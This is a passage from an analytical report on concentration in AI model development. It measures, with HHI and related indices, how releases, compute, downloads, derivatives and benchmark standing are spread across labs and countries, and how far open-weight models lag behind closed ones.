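| HHI | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Effective number of actors | 10 | 8 |

Releases look slightly more evenly spread in 2025 than over the whole period from 2014 to 2025. Google had 29% of the credits for the whole period, while OpenAI, the leader in 2025, had 21% of that year's. But the two lists aren't fully comparable, so the difference between eight and ten effective actors is too small to establish a trend.

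Both lists stop at 20 organisations, which matters more for the longer period. The 2025 list has 90 credits for a year with 95 models, so it leaves out little. The longer list has 661 credits for about 800 models, so it omits many small contributors and makes the field look more concentrated than it was. Calculating each organisation's share of all models, instead of its share of the listed credits, roughly corrects for this. The HHI is then about 0.09 for both lists, and the difference between them disappears.

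Combining several years, by contrast, can lower the HHI. Suppose one lab releases every model in one year and another lab releases the same number the next year. The HHI is 1 in each year but 0.50 for the two years together. The combined index can't be higher than the average for the separate years (weighted by the number of models), so releases in a typical year before 2025 may have been more concentrated than they appear in the long list.

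Stanford HAI also gives each organisation full credit for a joint model. The four universities on the 2025 list have nine credits between them, although universities alone produced only one model and shared five with companies. This double counting tends to lower the HHI in years with many joint models. The lists don't show how many credits are duplicates, so they can't be converted to fractional counts.

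Concentration rose from 2024 to 2025 when single years are compared, which avoids the problem of combining them. Stanford HAI's first count for 2024 lists 15 organisations, with an HHI of 0.084, or about 12 effective actors. The top 15 for 2025 have an HHI of 0.111, or about nine effective actors. The text and chart for 2024 give different totals for Google and Alibaba, but the HHI is roughly 0.08 with either version.

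Late additions are a bigger problem. The first count for 2024 missed more than a third of the models that Epoch AI now lists for that year, and nobody seems to have published a revised total for each organisation. If the additions were mostly from small labs, 2024 was less concentrated than it first appeared. But 2025 may also have many late additions, and its first count came sooner after the year ended, so these figures can't show whether releases became more concentrated between 2024 and 2025.

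The near-disappearance of universities is much clearer, and it can happen even as releases become more evenly spread across organisations. Suppose one company releases 40 models and 20 universities release three each. The HHI is 0.4² + 20 × 0.03² = 0.178, which gives an effective number of 5.6 equal-sized organisations. Later, ten companies release ten models each and the universities release none. The HHI falls to 0.10 and the effective number rises to ten, although the universities' share has dropped from 60% to zero. Something similar may have happened in the register, as newer companies such as Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek joined the leaders while universities nearly disappeared.

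All these figures also give every release the same weight. A company that releases five versions of a model in a year can outrank one that releases a single better model, although Epoch AI reduces this problem by preferring the version that took the most compute. *Artificial Intelligence* also measured use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. The HHI for use was about 0.115, compared with about 0.049 for the organisations releasing models in 2025, so use was more concentrated than releases. OpenRouter is only one service, and its data leave out people who use a company's own app or website.

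### Models above a computing threshold

Training compute is a less subjective criterion than notability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so Epoch AI made a separate list of models above that level. In mid-2025 it had 33 models from 12 developers:

| Developer | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
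| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Meta, xAI, Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu | 2 each |
| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia | 1 each |

None of the developers is a university. The HHI is 0.14, equivalent to about seven developers with equal shares. The threshold list is therefore more concentrated than the notable models of 2025, where the equivalent number is about ten, and far more concentrated than the 164 models in *Artificial Intelligence*, where it is about 20. All three samples come from Epoch AI's data, and the equivalent number of developers is lower where the bar for inclusion is higher. The samples cover different periods, however, since the threshold list goes back to 2023.

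To find these models, Epoch AI checked the releases of companies known to have enough chips, then looked through benchmark leaderboards for high scores from lesser-known labs. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. This search would probably find any widely used model, but could miss one that its developer had never tested in public.

Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of many language models whose developers had disclosed too little to calculate it directly. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute it knew. For a model with unknown compute, it read off the compute matching the model's score on each curve and took the median across the available benchmarks.

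Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and 90% of the errors were between factors of 1.1 and 5.0. Errors of this size can easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have put it on the list by mistake.

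Epoch AI describes only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and none is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For eight models it gives no figure, but infers from their quality and their developers' resources that they must exceed the threshold. It found another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be. The total of 33 is therefore quite uncertain, though removing any of the three leaders would take several errors about the same company.

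Kumar and Manning found that no notable model with a compute estimate had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2022, and that four had by the end of 2023. They forecast 77 by the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 51 to 119. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Epoch AI's page still had the mid-2025 list in late 2026, so there is no full count to compare with the forecast.

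A register with a fixed compute threshold includes more developers over time even if none of them catches up with the leader. Suppose that every developer increases its training compute 4.6-fold each year, the growth rate in Epoch AI's main projection. A developer with one hundredth of the leader's compute will reach the leader's present level in about three years, because 4.6³ is roughly 100. By then the leader's compute will also have grown about 100-fold, so more developers will have crossed the threshold, but the ratio between their compute and the leader's will be the same.

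Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses a relative threshold, defining frontier models as those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. This threshold rises as developers release larger models, and a new developer can enter the group only by training a model larger than one of the current ten. All ten could come from one developer or from ten different ones, so the number of developers need not rise as computing gets cheaper.

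Far fewer developers on the mid-2025 list meet a relative threshold than the 12 above the fixed one. The ten largest models with a compute estimate came from six developers, and only five developers had a model within a factor of ten of the largest, xAI's Grok-3. The eight models without estimates are unlikely to add developers, because they all came from OpenAI and Google, which are already counted. Errors in the other estimates could change these counts by one or two.

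The number of models close in size to the largest has not risen steadily. Kumar and Manning found that seven models in 2020 were within a factor of ten of the largest at the time, as were 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI, using data since 2010, finds that the number of models near the largest grew by 11% a year, but describes the trend as weak. The total number of notable models grew by about 20% a year over the same period.

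Kumar and Manning also looked at the largest model's share of each year's training compute. It was 46% in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, and 15% in 2022. It rose to about 37% in 2023 with Google's Gemini Ultra, then fell to around 10% in 2024. A low share leaves room for more developers to train at that scale, since at most two could do so if each needed half of all the compute. But these percentages cover only known, notable models, and one unusually large training run can reverse the trend.

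### Developers with models on the market

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 policy brief from the OECD, shows the clearest growth in the number of developers. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers rose from nine to 47, and the number of text models on offer rose from 22 to 453.

The brief also counts the developers on the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance available at each price. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. A model is on the frontier if no other model offers at least the same quality for less money. Suppose one model scores 90 and costs $10, a second scores 70 and costs $1, and a third scores 65 and costs $2. Only the first two are on the frontier, because the second is better and cheaper than the third.

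In three years, the number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight, including large technology companies and newer AI firms from the United States and China. Few models stay on it for more than a few months. This is good evidence that new companies can challenge established ones, but a developer can reach the frontier with a cheap, fairly weak model, so the eight developers' models are not necessarily close to the most capable ones.

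Growth in the number of models for sale might by itself put more developers on the frontier. A market of 22 models may have only a few combinations of price and quality that no other model beats. There are likely to be many more among 453 models, which range from tiny and almost free to large and expensive, and different companies can specialise in different price ranges. The rise from two developers to eight reflects a wider range of products as well as stronger competition at the top.

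The OECD's method of collecting data matters even more for the count of developers. *AIKoD data*, a note on the database behind this work, describes how OECD researchers gather prices from the public websites of 51 cloud providers, companies that run models for customers over the internet. They match each model with its published test scores. They calculate the price of a text model as a weighted average, with a weight of three quarters on the price of the text a customer sends and one quarter on the price of the text the model produces, and adjust it for hidden reasoning.

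The sample leaves out models that developers keep private or that customers can run only on their own machines. It may also miss fast-growing new providers and Chinese models, the latter because the researchers can't reach some Chinese websites. A university that releases a model's weights will appear only if a cloud provider sells access to the model.

The figure of nine developers for January 2024 is far too low to count everyone who could build a language model. Stanford's Ecosystem Graphs, the register used in Stanford HAI's 2024 report, listed 149 foundation models released in 2023. Universities alone had built 28 of them. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) used the same register and counted over 160 organisations by early 2025. Foundation models also include image and other systems, but that can hardly account for the whole difference.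 Part of the OECD's increase must therefore come from existing developers starting to sell through cloud providers.

The number of models is even less reliable as a measure of new research. The OECD counts two models as separate if they differ in any of six characteristics, including the date of the last update and the amount of text they can handle at once. A company that updates its model three times can therefore add three entries. The average developer had 2.4 models in January 2024 and 9.6 in April 2026, so most of the growth in entries came from developers having more models each.

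The OECD describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few companies dominate it, but doesn't publish each developer's market share. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that business ties between AI companies, such as those between suppliers and customers, became more concentrated from December 2022 to June 2026, even as the number of companies rose.

Many of the 1,204 companies with ties related to AI models had only a few, so the Gini coefficient was very high, at 0.87. But the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) was only 0.036, the same as if about 28 companies had equal shares of the ties. A company may have many ties because it buys other firms' models, so these figures describe commercial connections better than research ability.

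## What downloads of open-weight models show

Registers record who releases models, but not whether anyone uses them. For open-weight models, download logs are a closer measure of use, and they include hundreds of thousands of small models that would never count as notable. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the site's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Their data cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

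### Cleaning the logs

Much of the download traffic on Hugging Face is automated. For example, automated tests of vLLM, a program for running language models, repeatedly download OPT-125M, a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues therefore count at most one download per user per day. They also drop models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removes more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads. For their main trends, they count only downloads of models less than a year old at the time, because automated traffic eventually swamps the real use of older models.

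Downloads of one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, suggest how much cleaning can change download counts. People and programs downloaded the model, which turns text into lists of numbers that search programs can compare, 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), summarizing a Hugging Face report. That is about 70% of the cleaned total for all models over five years.

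The one-year rule also excludes some real use. If a company has relied on the same search model since 2022, its downloads stop counting in 2023. The rule also favors developers who release a new version every few months over those whose models stay in use longer. Longpre and colleagues argue that better or more efficient versions usually appear within a year.

Downloads are extremely unequal among models. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face receive 99.2% of downloads, which implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.98. But 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 downloads, so the coefficient mostly reflects a huge number of experimental models that few people other than their creators use. Hugging Face (2026) reports even greater concentration at the top, with just 200 models accounting for 49.6% of downloads. This seems to be a slip. In Longpre and colleagues' data, the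 2,875 models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week account for 49.6% of downloads.

### From three American companies to thousands of uploaders

Longpre and colleagues divide the history into three periods. In the first, which lasted until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers for over 90%. The popular models were small, averaging 217 million parameters, and most of them classified text or prepared it for searching. In 2021 the HHI was about 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries. The paper lists these two values in the opposite order, which appears to be a mistake, because the United States had over 60% of downloads and that share contributes at least 0.36 to the index for countries.

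The second period began when the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022. Hobbyists adapted it to particular artistic styles, often with LoRA adapters, which are small add-on files that alter a model's behaviour without changing its original parameters. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to over 50%, and the HHI fell steeply, especially in early 2024.

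Part of this change may come from the one-year rule. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that Hugging Face began recording creation dates only in March 2022 and gave every older model that date. If Longpre and colleagues relied on those dates, BERT and the other popular early models would all have dropped out of the count in March 2023. This can't be the whole explanation, because the three companies' share was already falling in 2022.

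In the third period, from late 2024, the HHI began to rise again as DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, gained users. Together they had 14% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The published shares of the ten largest uploaders in that year imply an HHI of about 0.05, equivalent to about 20 uploaders of equal size. Concentration was still far below its 2021 level.

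Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025. Most of the share they lost went to individual users, whose share rose from 17% to 39%. Universities stayed at about 9%, although they had almost disappeared from the registers of notable models. A small, useful model can attract as many downloads as an expensive one, so the costs that keep universities off those registers matter less for downloads.

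The shares by country show how much of this activity has no clear home:

| Uploader's location | Downloads, 2020 to 2025 | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no country assigned | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |

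China's share of downloads was only 1.3 percentage points higher than the United States' in the latest year, and more than half of all downloads were of models not attributed to any country. Many of the uploaders of these unattributed models were distributing modified versions of American or Chinese models.

### Who gets credit for an adapted model

Downloads can appear more or less distributed depending on whether adapted models are credited to their uploaders or to the developers of their base models. Suppose two companies upload the only models on a site, and A gets 60 downloads and B gets 40. By the following year, three volunteer groups have joined: C offers compressed copies of A's model, D fine-tunes A's model, and E fine-tunes B's. The total is again 100 downloads, but the site now has five uploaders and still only two base-model developers.

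| | First year | Second year, by uploader | Second year, by base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60 | 20 | 70 |
| Company B | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Group C | | 30 | |
| Group D | | 20 | |
| Group E | | 10 | |
| HHI | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Effective number of actors | 1.9 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

Concentration falls by more than half when downloads are credited to uploaders, but rises slightly when they are credited to the companies that trained the original models, because 70 of the 100 downloads are now of A's model or versions of it. Only two organisations trained a model from scratch in either year.

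An account called lmstudio-community had 16.4% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share of any uploader, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. It converts other developers' models into formats that run more easily on ordinary computers, rather than developing its own. Two accounts that do similar work, comfy and mlx-community, had another 8% between them.

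Counting downloads by uploader can also exaggerate concentration. The square of lmstudio-community's share makes up about half of the HHI of 0.05. Crediting its downloads to the companies that made the models would lower the index if the downloads were spread fairly evenly across many companies, but raise it if most were of DeepSeek and Qwen models.

When Longpre and colleagues plotted developers' shares of downloads over time, they credited derivative models to the developers of the base models. Relabelled copies alone therefore don't explain the rise of developers outside the top 20. But annotators traced the origins of only the 2,875 models in the detailed sample, so the uploader of a less popular, untraced derivative would still have received the credit.

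### Whether uploaders are independent research groups

Family trees of models show more clearly what these uploaders are doing. Laufer and colleagues examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the tags in which uploaders name a model's parent. One of their examples starts with a Granite language model from IBM and contains 147 models in five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, of which thirteen were quantised versions and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own. A count of models would include all 147, though only one is a base model and many of the others are the same model in another format.

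Laufer and colleagues also compared the descriptive tags of related models. Two models derived from the same parent were more like each other than like the parent. The opposite would usually be true if each uploader had changed the model in a different direction. Uploaders tended to make the same changes, such as listing fewer languages, usually keeping English, as one would expect if many people were following similar recipes with the same software. The comparison uses only tags and descriptions, so two models that look alike could still come from quite different experiments.

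The documentation suggests that many derivatives took little work. A derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derivatives have descriptions whose wording indicates that software wrote them. Still, adaptation can be serious research. More than a third of the university and company papers on foundation models that Hao and colleagues collected were about adapting them. Some family trees on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations deep, so people also build on one another's modifications.

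The trees are incomplete, because uploaders don't always name a parent. Different sizes of the same model also count as separate families, so Alibaba can be at the root of many trees. Merged models, which average the parameters of two or more others, have several parents. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) traced 143 models related to Qwen2.5-7B, some of them merged. The one with the most connections was the version Alibaba itself had trained to follow instructions. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that each derivative has exactly one parent and that no intermediate model is missing, but neither is true of Hugging Face as a whole.

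The choice of base models is much more concentrated than the set of uploaders. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted the new derivatives that people made each month from about 1,500 prominent language models. They left out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that merely repackage a model for local use. The leader's share alone sets a minimum for the HHI, and so a maximum for the effective number of base-model developers:

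| Month | Leading developer | Share of new derivatives | HHI, at least | Effective number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mistral (France) | 57% | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| August 2024 | Meta | 44% | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| February 2026 | Alibaba | 69% | 0.48 | 2.1 |

The leader has changed twice, which suggests that no company's lead among people who adapt models is permanent. But at each of these dates, most of these people depended on a handful of developers, and by early 2026 most depended on Alibaba. The number of uploaders therefore overstates the number of independent research groups, at least in language modelling. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, existing derivatives would still work, but their makers would need another developer to release a better base model.

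The supply of base models has grown, and users have more developers to choose from, although most choose the same one. Hugging Face reports that Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to over 100 in 2025, and that ByteDance and Tencent each released eight or nine times as many as before. South Korea's government chose five domestic organisations to build competitive models, and three Korean models were trending on the site at the same time in February 2026.

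### Chinese and American models in 2026

In Lambert and Brand's data, total downloads of Chinese language models since late 2023 passed those of American models in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total, so China's lead comes mostly from one company's models.

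The size of China's lead in downloads is less certain than its existence. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the daily figures until July 2025, but added unfiltered counts from August, just as China moved ahead. Some of the later growth may therefore be spikes that they would previously have removed. Their figures for new derivatives do not have this change in method, and show China's share rising from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Chinese models' share of the text processed by open-weight models on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

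The way downloads are counted can change which company leads. Longpre and colleagues count only the first request for a model's files each day, and only for models created in the year they measure. In their figures for the year to August 2025, DeepSeek has twice Qwen's share. Lambert and Brand count every request, including repeated ones, which favours small models that automated systems load often. In their figures, Qwen had 325 million downloads by September 2025, while DeepSeek had only 128 million by January 2026. Six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models of six other companies combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

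Published estimates of China's share of downloads also differ because analysts treat uploaders not assigned to a country differently. Hugging Face's March 2026 report puts China's share at 41% for the preceding year, while Longpre and colleagues put it at 17.1% for the latest year they studied. If Longpre and colleagues' figures excluded uploaders not assigned to a country, China's share would be 40% and the United States' would be 37%. The two estimates cover different periods, but the treatment of these uploaders could explain nearly all of the gap.

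Alibaba reported an even larger number in August 2026, saying that people had downloaded its models more than 3 billion times in six months. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares this with Hugging Face's 2026 totals of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. The comparison is doubtful because Alibaba's figure may include downloads from other websites. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads on Hugging Face in February, a rate that would give about 920 million over six months. Monthly downloads would have had to more than triple to reach 3 billion on Hugging Face alone.

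Counts of derivative models vary for similar reasons. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google. The total depends heavily on what counts as a derivative. In March, Hugging Face found over 200,000 models that mention Qwen in their tags, but 113,000 that name it as a parent.

American models look stronger when the comparison allows for size and age. Small models attract far more downloads than large ones, and a model that came out last month has had little time to collect any. Lambert and Brand therefore divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most-downloaded model in its size class at the same age:

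RAM = downloads of the model after t days / downloads of the tenth-ranked model after t days

The Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) divides a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 751,000 downloads after 14 days, compared with 84,000 for the tenth-ranked model, so its score was about 9. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20 after 180 days, the best result among recent large models at that age, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. Because RAM measures popularity within a size class, and few models are as large as gpt-oss-120b, a model that size can score high with a modest number of downloads.

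Credit for large American models can also be misleading. The AI Wire reports that most American open-weight releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese models. Their downloads would be credited to the United States if counted by uploader, but to China if counted by base model. New American developers of base models still have relatively few downloads. Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI and IBM together had about 54 million from August 2025 to late March 2026.

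### Uploads and GitHub projects

Upload figures measure how many people are building models and datasets, whether or not anyone else uses them. Stanford HAI reports that the number of models added to Hugging Face each year more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, to about 1.2 million, and that dataset uploads quadrupled. An automated script can upload hundreds of quantised copies in a day, so the number of uploads has probably grown faster than the number of people doing research.

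Stanford HAI also counts AI projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. There were 1,549 in 2011 and about 5.6 million in 2025. Most are personal experiments, and only 206,880 had at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. The American share of these better-known projects has fallen from nearly 80% in 2011.

| Region | Projects with at least ten stars, 2025 | Share of all stars up to 2025 |
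|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.7% | 43% |
| Rest of the world | 27.6% | 22% |
| Europe | 24.5% | 19% |
| China | 11.0% | 13% |
| India | 5.2% | 4% |

Work on AI software has spread to more countries, though American projects still attract more than their share of attention. This may be partly because most of the early projects were American and have had longer to collect stars.

China's share has been roughly level since 2019, despite its rise in papers and models. Chinese developers also share code on domestic sites such as Gitee and GitCode, which Stanford HAI doesn't cover, so its figures probably understate China's share. For China and Hong Kong, the figures rely on the location people state in their profiles, because so many users there connect through networks that disguise their location.

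None of these regional figures measures concentration among labs. If 20 companies, each in a different country, produced all the popular projects, the figures would look balanced across regions even though very few organisations did the work.

### Use that the logs miss

People don't download anything when they use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through an API, or DeepSeek's models through its own app. Download logs therefore omit the most widely used closed models. Even for open-weight models, API use can give a different ranking from downloads. Xiaomi released its large model MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of open-model text on OpenRouter, where DeepSeek led with 31.1%, but it didn't have a comparable number of downloads.

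OpenRouter isn't a reliable substitute for download logs either. Longpre and colleagues considered using it but decided against it because it has a limited range of users and models and attracts people looking for models that they can't get through another API. Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so a company with many moderately popular models could be missing.

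Download counts also miss the use of private copies. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 10,000 employees adds one download, while a student who downloads the same model every day for a month adds 30. Cloud companies also serve customers from their own copies of popular models. Download counts probably understate commercial use the most, because companies have more reason than hobbyists to store a model permanently.

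Users are also getting harder to define because coding agents, AI programs that write and run software, now download models directly. A limit of one download per user per day works less well if one person can run dozens of agents. Hugging Face's data on agent traffic are erratic. The AI Wire reports that Anthropic's Claude Code produced 67.8% of this traffic in April 2026, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July.

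The logs cover only downloads from Hugging Face. Alibaba also distributes Qwen through its own platform, ModelScope, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. These figures therefore probably understate how much people in China use Chinese models.

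## How far followers lag behind the leading models

Downloads depend on a model's size, price and convenience as well as its ability, so a company can top the download charts with models well behind the best closed ones. Analysts measure how close other labs are to the leaders by comparing benchmark scores, and usually express the difference as a lag in days or months. In this section, "the frontier" means the most capable released models, because outsiders can't score unreleased ones.

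### Turning scores into months

Measuring the lag requires putting models of different ages on one scale. A single benchmark can't do this, because one that separated the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026. An index can link an old benchmark to a new one through models tested on both, whose scores show how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a Progress Index for comparisons over time, because the benchmarks in its main index change between versions.

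The second step is to find the date when the leader first reached the follower's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with the Progress Index. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on 1 September. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag had grown to 93 days, and Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the best closed score to 368.

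A follower's lag behind the leading models can be measured on the day it releases a model or on any later date. The current lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Suppose a follower releases a better model every 90 days, and each is 60 days behind when it comes out. Its current lag will range from 60 to 150 days and average 105. Using the same releases, one analyst could correctly report a lag of two months and another a lag of three and a half.

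Small differences in score can also produce large differences in lag, because leaders improve in steps. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 300 in January and one that scores 340 in June. A follower that scores 301 in September is three months behind, since no model reached 301 before June, but a follower that scores 300 in the same month is eight months behind.

The scores used to measure this lag are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. At 151.6, it seems to match Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. At the bottom of the interval, it only matches OpenAI's GPT-5, from more than eight months earlier, and at the top it has no lag. Other models' intervals also extend further above their scores than below, so the models probably share much of the error, and comparisons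 between them are more reliable than this range suggests. Still, the data aren't precise enough to measure the lag to the day.

### Estimates from 2026

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before 3 December. That puts American open-weight developers about three months behind Moonshot. These figures describe only the best follower, so they don't show how many labs are close to the frontier.

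Averages over several models give similar results. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been behind the leading models by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models were about 4.4 months behind. It used data from METR, a group that tests models, on the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a person would need.

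The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture. In cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

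The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity because the lag gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can use the same abilities without a company's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The model did about as well as closed models released four months before it.

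AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence for two reasons. It has few such simulations, and a model may stall because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill.

| Ability | Date | Lag of best open-weight models | Source |
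|---|---|---|---|
| General | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General, American models only | December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| General, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry |

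The two cybersecurity estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

A follower can also be only a few months behind the leading models and still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 to be "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" in cybersecurity. This is consistent with a lag of a few months. Two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest advances AISI had recorded, so a follower that had nearly caught up in March could be far behind in May without having slowed down.

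### Gaps between the top labs and countries

Stanford HAI compares models by their ratings on Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The ratings resemble those in chess. On the usual chess scale, a model with a lead of d points should win this share of votes:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Applying the formula to Stanford HAI's ratings gives:

| Comparison | Lead in points | Leader's expected share of votes |
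|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Google, early 2023 | 205 | 76% |
| Best closed over best open-weight model, May 2023 | 174 | 73% |
| Best closed over best open-weight model, August 2024 | 7 | 51% |
| Best closed over best open-weight model, March 2026 | 49 | 57% |
| Best American over best Chinese model, February 2025 | 5 | 51% |
| Best American over best Chinese model, March 2026 | 39 | 56% |
| First over fourth lab, March 2026 | 22 | 53% |

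Stanford HAI also gives these leads as percentages, such as 3.4% for the closed models' lead in March 2026. Those percentages have little meaning because the zero point of the rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would make the percentages much smaller without changing any expected vote.

By these votes, the four leading labs (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) were almost level in March 2026, and the best Chinese models were close behind. Stanford HAI concludes that the gap between the United States and China has effectively closed, though the best American model's lead was larger in March 2026 than a year earlier.

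Small gaps between models on Arena may partly reflect what people ask there. If several models answer everyday questions well, voters can't easily tell which is better at harder work. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a model's rating depends partly on how well its developer has adapted it to the site. Developers may be able to test several versions of a model privately, and some have more Arena data to train on than others.

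Epoch AI's index, which doesn't rely on votes, also showed the leading models close together in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both at 166, just behind another Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That put Anthropic about eight points ahead of Google's best October score, a lead as large as the average gap between open and closed models earlier in the year. The gap between evenly matched labs can therefore widen and narrow again within weeks, depending on which lab released a model most recently.

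Epoch AI also revises its scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an earlier Epoch AI score of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, two points below the October figure. If eight points correspond to about four months, a two-point revision corresponds to about one month.

### The lag since 2023

In 2023 the gap was wide. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged scores on four benchmarks, scaling each so that the best model of the period scored 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7, and Meta's Llama 2-70B, a leading open-weight model, averaged 39.9. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the leading model when it came out in July 2024, according to Raschka.

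After that the estimates conflict. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page based on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, finds that the lag peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. SemiAnalysis finds that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the lag would be about seven months.

*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. R1 was among the first open-weight models to work through problems at length before answering, so its scores probably rose most on tests that reward such reasoning. Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, longer than Llama 3.1's. The same model can therefore look like a breakthrough or an ordinary release, depending on which tests an index includes.

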